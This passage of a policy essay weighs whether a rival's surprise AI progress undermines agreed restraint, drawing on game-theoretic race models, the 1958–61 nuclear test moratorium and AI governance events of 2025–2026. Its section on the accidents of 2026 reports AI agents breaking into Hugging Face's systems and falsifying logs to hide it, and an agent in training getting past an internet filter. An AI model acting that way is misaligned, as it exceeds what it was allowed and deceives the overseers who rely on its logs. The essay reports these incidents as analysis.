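The evidence is strongest for chips. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency after the summons to Nvidia, and the import limits of 2026 fit that forecast. Rhodium Group, a research firm, says American controls and Chinese responses have snowballed, each provoking the other. The Global Times agrees that the controls may have sped China up, but it has an interest in persuading Americans to drop them. Its two figures for self-sufficiency do not show whether the rise quickened after the first broad controls in 2022 or after R1, and China had been subsidising its chip industry since 2014.

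Even if the controls changed Chinese policy, that would not prove that talk of a Sputnik moment did. The controls began more than two years before R1, and they constrain China whatever Americans call the competition. None of the clear signs of a race to AGI has appeared, though that is where the race narrative should have had its greatest effect. Chinese companies still publish their weights, and AI Plus, released seven months after the panic, focuses on adoption. Rendall and colleagues' warning that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold is a prediction.

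One small piece of evidence suggests how the prediction could come true. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark cannot show that the government changed course, but by this account Chinese supporters of restraint faced the same objection that American ones had faced since R1, that the other side would not wait.

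## Whether a surprise breakthrough breaks agreed restraint

The objection that a rival will not wait applies to agreements already in force as well as to proposed ones. Suppose two governments have promised to hold back a dangerous technology, and one of them then achieves something the other thought was years away. The argument that their agreement will now collapse has four premises:

1. Each government holds back only because of what it believes about its rival's position.
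2. A surprise changes that belief.
3. Fear of losing rank or security then makes waiting costly.
4. A government can leave the agreement faster than it can check what its rival has done.

The argument needs all four, and each has exceptions.

### Objections to the premises

Restraint often depends on beliefs about rivals. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), Kaplow describes such institutions as bargains in which each state complies only as long as the others do, but is often unsure whether they are. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model of firms whose technology could cause a disaster for everyone. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, with each holding out in the hope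 that another will give up first.

But governments also hold back for reasons unrelated to a rival's progress. In May 1954 Eisenhower told the National Security Council that accepting a pause in nuclear tests would put the Soviet Union in an awkward position. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). A government that wants a better reputation, or fears its own technology, still has that reason to hold back after its rival advances.

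A surprise changes beliefs less when people already have good information. Kaplow argues that an institution's track record reduces members' doubts about each other, so one alarming event should matter less after ten quiet years than after one quiet year. Officials may also know more than the public. American radar stations in Turkey had tracked Soviet missile launches for two years before Aviation Week reported this in October 1957, according to Wilkinson's article for Marine Corps University Press. Voters learned much more from Sputnik than the CIA did, so a surprise may threaten an agreement mainly through domestic politics.

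Racing may be worse for a country than waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that could build superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies the advantage of winning from nothing to everything. A moratorium can then be in the countries' own interest, depending on how much winning is worth and how uncertain they are that superintelligence is possible. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably decide differently.

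A government can announce its withdrawal from an agreement in a day, while examining a rival's rocket or AI model may take months. But the announcement doesn't give it a new weapon or a better model. If preparing one takes a year, the government has a year to check the facts and change its mind. An agreement is therefore in most danger when both sides have already prepared to leave it.

### A game with a breaking point

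A repeated game shows how a change of belief alone could end an agreement. In each period, two countries choose whether to hold back or race. Each receives 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone receives 5 for one period, but then the other races too, and both receive 1 in every later period.

Let d be the weight a country puts on the next period compared with the present one, and q the chance it sees, in each period, that the agreement will collapse into racing. Open racing would give it 1 per period in any case, so only the amount above 1 matters. Holding back yields 2 extra in this period and the same again in each later period that the agreement survives, which adds up to 2/(1 − d(1 − q)). Leaving yields 4 extra, once. Restraint therefore holds if:

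d(1 − q) ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At d = 0.6 and q = 0, holding back is worth an extra 5 and leaving is worth 4, so the agreement holds. If the perceived risk q rises to 0.2, the weight on future gains falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Holding back is then worth only about 3.8, and the agreement fails. The agreement fails once the perceived risk exceeds about 17 per cent, or 44 per cent for a more patient country with d = 0.9.

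The payoffs are the same in both cases. If a surprise persuaded a government that the deal had a one-in-five chance of collapsing each period, the government would leave, even if its estimate was wrong. Its rival might notice its doubts and start to doubt the deal too.

The game takes q as given, so it can't show how much a surprise should change q. It also leaves out the harm of being caught unprepared. If the rival might leave first, and the country still holding back would then receive 0 for one period, the breaking point at d = 0.6 falls from 17 per cent to about 11 per cent.

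The danger of the technology, by contrast, makes restraint easier to keep. If racing alone is so risky that its payoff is 2 instead of 5, neither country is tempted to leave the agreement as long as it trusts the other. Each would race only if it feared that its rival was about to, so reassurance could save the agreement. The game assumes that a collapse is permanent and that the countries are equal. But governments can negotiate again, and one country may get so far ahead that the other can no longer punish it.

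Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking much as the game supposes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) analysed the choices of 338 people paired as rivals in a race game. In each round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing the race. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

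Players were more likely to take a risk after their opponent had taken one. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, the one ahead was less likely to take a risk, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just taken a risk and the opponent had not, the same estimates imply that the player was slightly more likely to take another risk if ahead.

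The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which were about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it. They looked for the patterns above afterwards, so those patterns need a new test. The players also made no promises to each other, so the experiment is better evidence about racing than about breaking agreements.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

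Formal models of technology races suggest that better information about rivals sometimes makes matters worse, even though it seems like the obvious remedy if mistaken beliefs can end an agreement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow a team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

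A team receives 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if another team does, where e measures enmity. Every team receives 0 in a disaster, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore discourage a challenge by keeping its safety no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 can set its safety at 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If it is ahead by only 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent.

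The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

It is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if their capabilities are close. Making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them secret when enmity is low and taking care greatly reduces a team's chance of winning, as in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy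 may prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, then:

probability that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and more than 99 per cent at m = 50.

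Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change the result, while those that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only when small leads are decisive. In their main example, public information became more dangerous than private information once m exceeded about 6.

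In another version of the race, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state's caution still slows it down just as much, but the state controls only part of the risk. If enmity is strong (0.9 on the same scale), capabilities are unknown, and both states' precautions count equally, each state takes only 55 per cent as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This figure applies only if the state would not have chosen complete safety.

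A surprise can therefore increase the danger by showing that the rivals are closer than they thought. It can also show that a method works, which makes further effort seem more likely to succeed. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries went on publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the American government spent heavily and pressed ahead despite fears about safety. But if a surprise shows that one side is far ahead, the models suggest the other may stop trying to catch up.

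The space race is a poor fit for the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use it as an example of a close race that public information made riskier. They write that Sputnik caught American policymakers by surprise, though the CIA had told Eisenhower it was expected. Their model also concerns disasters that harm everyone, whereas the best-known loss from America's hurry in 1957 was its own Vanguard rocket. The case supports their claim that publicity led to a race, but not that the race endangered the world.

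### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union had no agreement to limit missiles, satellites or nuclear tests when Sputnik was launched in October 1957, so the launch could not break one. It shows only that a great surprise does not always make later restraint impossible.

Sputnik contributed to an arms build-up, but it also brought scientists into the White House. Rigden's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007) describes an Oval Office meeting that the physicist Hans Bethe remembered as an "unforgettable hour". Eisenhower upgraded his science advisory committee, which then developed arguments for limiting nuclear tests and studied how to detect violations.

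Some Americans also saw Sputnik as an opportunity for diplomacy. Six days after the launch Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, urged other members not to miss the chance to reserve space for peaceful purposes, according to *The Province of All Mankind*. Within about a year the UN had set up a committee that later became the main forum for negotiating the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Restraint was partly a way to compete for prestige, since many Americans wanted a vivid contrast with Khrushchev, who emphasised the military uses of rockets.

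The test moratorium had causes besides Sputnik. Fear of radioactive fallout had grown since 1954, when an American test exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to it, and the Soviet Union had been calling for a ban since the mid-1950s. Eisenhower was interested in a ban but reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which, like the Pentagon, wanted to continue testing. His new advisers gave him technical arguments for stopping.

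In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued on 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) stressed that Soviet experts had agreed that supervising a ban was technically possible. He offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did not resume its tests. All three nuclear powers then hurried to complete tests before that date.

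The pause survived several shocks that might have ended it.

| Date | Shock | What happened to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| November 1958 | The Soviet Union continued testing after the talks opened | The United States did not resume testing |
| 1959 | New American data suggested, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to detect | The talks stalled, but the pause continued |
| May 1960 | The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane | Hopes of a treaty faded, but the pause continued |
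| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing | The United States resumed underground tests within weeks |

Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, complained on 7 November that the Soviet Union had continued testing during the talks, which openly breached the condition of his offer to suspend American tests. By the logic of the game, he should have abandoned the moratorium, but he did not. Belief in a missile gap persisted throughout the moratorium and did not end it either, probably because the pause applied to warhead tests and left the United States free to build missiles.

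The promise became steadily weaker. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pauses to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until somebody else did. Time magazine observed that Washington would therefore risk a propaganda loss if it tested first. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* shows that American officials were divided that December. Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested that they privately regard the pause as continuing from week to week. Later that month, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* declared the United States free to resume tests but promised to announce any resumption in advance.

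In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), American intelligence analysts gave several reasons for the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing. Soviet commanders wanted new tests, most urgently for missile defences. The West had also refused to make concessions over Berlin despite a series of Soviet military gestures, and nuclear explosions were a more forceful way to show determination. The analysts thought Moscow had decided in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months in case it wanted to use them.

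The analysts wrote within days of the first test and inferred most of the motives, but Khrushchev's public explanation partly matched theirs. On 9 September he blamed Western threats over his proposed peace treaty with Germany, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. Neither explanation involves a surprise American breakthrough. The analysts did think that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume testing first, which resembles a high q in the game. But by July or August the Americans seemed to have made no such decision, and the Soviet Union went ahead anyway.

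Kennedy's response partly contradicts the claim that governments abandon agreed restraint before they assess a rival's breakthrough. He resumed underground tests in mid-September, about two weeks after Soviet tests began, but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* describes months of hesitation, during which a panel led by Bethe assessed about 50 Soviet tests and found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. This assessment delayed American atmospheric tests but did not prevent them. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

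### Whether near parity helps

Models of races without an agreement make near parity look like the worst situation, but that is also when an agreement can help most. The table applies the model by Armstrong and colleagues to two countries that know each other's capabilities, with enmity set at 0.5. It compares their race with an agreement to take complete care, under which the more capable country still wins.

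| Leader's advantage | Safety without an agreement | Gain from the agreement | Follower's further gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 for the leader, 0.4 for the follower | Almost 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 for the leader, 0.1 for the follower | Almost 0.1 |

When the countries are nearly level, the agreement is worth four times as much to each of them. Breaking it is also four times as tempting to the follower, which can win by giving up only a little safety. Both sides therefore have more reason to agree, but verification also matters more.

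The moratorium began while the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. According to a document in ICAAD's archive of nuclear records, Eisenhower's science advisers favoured an early halt in April 1958 because it would preserve American technical superiority for at least several years. They thought the United States could not keep that lead if both countries continued testing. A country that expects to be overtaken has a good reason to stop the race, but the trailing country's generals then have a reason to end the halt. Soviet military pressure for new tests in 1961 fits that pattern.

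How a wide gap affects safety depends on how hostile the countries are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of international races, finds that if competitors are only moderately adversarial, the follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. A desperate follower may gamble because it has little to lose.

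Governments also have to agree on how close they are in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of their capabilities are often inaccurate, so two governments may judge the balance differently. Each might even think it was behind, and then both would resist an agreement that froze their positions.

### Provisions for surprises

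Governments can plan for surprises when they write an agreement. They could list events that oblige them to meet, such as a sudden jump in scores on a test that both accept, and promise to keep to their limits until a joint expert group has reported. In the game, a review that lowered the perceived risk of collapse from 20 to 15 per cent would save the agreement at d = 0.6, because it would raise the product from 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 to 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51.

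The 1958 Geneva experts' work offers some encouragement because they agreed on a report within a single summer during the Cold War. But they left it unclear who would staff the control posts and who could order an inspection, and negotiators struggled with those questions for years. A list of triggers may also omit the most disturbing surprise because nobody thought of it. But if the list is too long, a government that wants to leave will always have an excuse to reopen the terms.

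Requiring notice before withdrawal makes leaving an agreement less profitable. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, allows a country to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Eisenhower's promise of December 1959 had set no minimum notice period. In the game, if notice gives the other country time to respond and reduces the payoff from leaving from 5 to 4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. At d = 0.6, the agreement would then survive a perceived risk of collapse of up to 44 per cent.

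Notice is much less useful if a country can prepare in secret before giving it. Soviet engineers had been readying test sites for months, and Eisenhower had openly continued American weapons research during the pause. This is why Kennedy later demanded inspections to detect preparations as well as tests. A limit on releasing AI models would have the same weakness if companies could finish training them and wait.

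Verification was the main obstacle to a complete test ban. In the early 1960s American negotiators usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to examine about a fifth of the unexplained seismic events on Soviet territory. If they chose events at random and every inspection was conclusive, a country that held five secret tests would have a 67 per cent chance of being caught. The Soviet Union would accept only about three inspections, which would reduce that chance to about 14 per cent. Kennedy was willing to go as low as five or six, but the two sides never agreed.

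Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is a serious problem for any agreement, because an inspection that proves a country is keeping its promise may also reveal how far behind it is. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could monitor without entering Soviet territory. It greatly reduced fallout but made underground testing routine, and France and China did not join. A limit that outsiders can check may be worth accepting even if much of the competition continues.

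Direct channels between leaders can help when an alarm is false or exaggerated. In 1963 Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, exchanged secret messages, and in June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech. These revived test-ban talks that had failed for years, and negotiators had a text by late July. Leaders can use such a channel to ask what a test or a new model means before they respond in public, because it is harder to back down from a public response.

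An explanation is worth little if the other side cannot check any of it, because a cheating government would offer one too. A false explanation is worse than none. For example, after a U-2 spy plane came down in the Soviet Union in May 1960, the American government claimed it had been studying the weather, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot.

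## What happened to restraint in AI after DeepSeek

The United States and China had made no promise to each other to limit AI when DeepSeek released R1, so the evidence on whether a rival's progress weakens restraint comes from separate decisions by governments and companies over the next two years. In some cases they gave a rival's progress as their reason. In others it was a plausible but unstated reason, or had no visible connection to the decision.

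| Decision | Date | Effect on restraint | Role of a rival's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| American refusal to sign the Paris declaration | February 2025 | Weakened it | Plausible, but not the main stated reason |
| British refusal to sign | February 2025 | Weakened it slightly | Irrelevant, on the government's account |
| Anthropic's new safety policy | February 2026 | Weakened it | Written into the policy |
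| "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI companies' employees | July 2026 | Asked for preparations | Named as an obstacle |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Summer and September 2026 | Strengthened it | Irrelevant, on the companies' accounts |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Strengthened it | Irrelevant, on the reported reason |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | November 2026 | Strengthened it | Counted as a cost |

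### The Paris declaration

Two weeks after the market fell, governments met in Paris for the summit where von der Leyen launched InvestAI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri also quotes his warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Vance clearly had China in mind, but his main complaint was about regulation. DeepSeek may have sharpened the speech without changing the policy behind it, since Trump had revoked Biden's order before the panic over R1.

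The British government objected that the declaration was too vague about global governance and neglected hard questions of national security. It may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, but deferring to an ally is a different motive from fearing a rival.

China signed the Paris summit declaration, so the summit is a poor example of a country rejecting restraint because its rival would not accept any. The declaration was also non-binding and did not limit anyone's models, so the US and UK refusals to sign it mattered mainly as a signal.

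### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

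There is a reasonable argument for this condition. If the company in second place stops, the leader will still build the dangerous model, and the most careful company may lose its influence over how the industry develops. But the condition lets companies continue when the race is closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts they will take the least care. If every company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause, however dangerous their models became.

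This is the clearest case of competition weakening a commitment, but the competitors that mattered were probably American. Amodei later wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese models were usually further behind. The day before the policy took effect, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which implies that DeepSeek was following Anthropic, not that it was a threat to take the lead.

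### The accidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, ran on OpenAI's models as part of a cybersecurity test. Nearly 700 took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

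Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Within a week, American companies faced a strong new Chinese rival, which was an argument for speeding up, and a serious failure of control, which was an argument for slowing down.

OpenAI slowed down briefly. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had paused some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

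A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

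A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

Anthropic had similar trouble, and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

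None of these explanations involved a rival. The companies also had commercial reasons to stop, since customers are unlikely to trust an agent that attacks strangers' computers. Part of this restraint was therefore ordinary quality control, which a company might practise even during a race.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July, about two weeks after K3 came out, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which had 1,224 signatures when thezvi printed its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

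The signatories feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing such research. They wanted governments to be able to slow down later, because competition made it hard for any company or country to do so alone. As thezvi emphasised, they were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

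K3 evidently did not discourage the signatories, but no company had to give up any competitive advantage to support preparations. The letter is stronger evidence that many people inside the companies were worried than that the companies would make a real sacrifice.

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objected that an agreement with China would slow only the United States, because outsiders could not verify what Chinese companies were doing. It compared the idea to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised to cut emissions early while China let its emissions rise until about 2030. Verification is a serious problem, but the signatories had acknowledged that the necessary tools did not exist and had asked for someone to build them.

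### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who had used DeepSeek to argue for tighter export controls, went further than the letter. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. Four months earlier, Anthropic was urging democracies not to squander their lead over China.

He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could hijack enough computers to take over much of the internet.

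Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
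2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
3. The United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposed an American slowdown if Chinese companies remained free to advance. He wanted stricter chip controls, more action against smuggling and distillation, and better protection against model theft. He thought widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate.

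The talks would start with narrow measures, such as compulsory testing before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considered a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

#### Objections to the plan

The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out that Amodei was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applied a mathematical model of a two-country race with four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei seemed to be preparing for the last. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Fewer chips could still slow the sprint, but Amodei's essay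 offered little that might persuade Beijing of the danger.

The same column argued that nobody knew how to measure the speed Amodei wanted to limit. He had cited the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but those limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

Others questioned Amodei's assumptions about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not shown how a small lead in AI would turn into military domination. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, warned that calling China a "grave danger" was a bad way to get it to negotiate. The first Chinese reaction supported his warning. The Global Times, quoted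 by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't think AI companies should police themselves. This is a fair objection to voluntary standards, but a weaker one to the laws Amodei also wanted.

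The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" a day later. He also said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues cite as an example of the race narrative. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

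Trump explicitly cited rivalry with China in his case against restraint, but he insisted that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. His argument depended on how much the winner stood to gain, so a weaker Chinese model or a larger American lead might not have changed his mind.

### What slowing down would cost

DeepSeek contributed more directly to the belief that the United States had no time to spare. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* begins with R1 and the widespread conclusion that China had caught up. It quotes David Sacks's argument that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". It accepts that the gap was about six months but argues that China could not have kept up without American help.

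ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examined how a slowdown would affect the gap between American and Chinese AI. It used an estimate by IFP, an American policy institute, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past progress, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimated that distillation cuts this lead by 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the lead measured in tests.

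A simple formula based on these figures shows how much the United States could give up. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R) − D

Here R is how many times more computing power the American companies have, and D is the time China saves by following them.

| American computing power | R | Lead if D stays at 6.5 months | Lead if following always recovers half |
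|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 | None | 3.3 months |

By this calculation, American companies could use half their computing power and stay three to five months ahead, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that a moderate slowdown would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A deeper cut would be risky, because whether they stayed ahead would depend on how China's gains from following changed. IFP had little evidence about those gains, and some of it came from DeepSeek's own experiments in distilling R1.

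Delaying releases could reduce the American lead even less. If American companies waited another six months to release each new model, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that slowing American development would slow China too. But delaying a release does not slow development inside the company, so it would do little to prevent an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a company's own tests.

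### A delay without an accident

In late November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and presented his company's own actions as a first step.

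Anthropic also adopted a small limit on its own pace. When a new model advances the frontier, the company must wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

He said that no incident had caused the delay in training, so this case fits the summer's pattern less well. But he had cited the attack on Hugging Face in September as a reason to slow down in general. The delay also went further than Anthropic's February policy required, since by his account none of the leading American companies had a large lead over the others.

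Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay used up 11 to 23 per cent of that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. The more immediate risk was that Anthropic would fall behind Google, which had released four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

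Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In effect, he was open to some delay but treated Chinese competition as a limit on how long Anthropic could wait.

### Talks with Beijing

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange by November, and China's State Council promised it in November.

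Neither government agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke more cautiously of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as other agents had done at Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

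Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the US-China relationship could support much more. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

The two sides had settled few practical details by their next summit. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the talks would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

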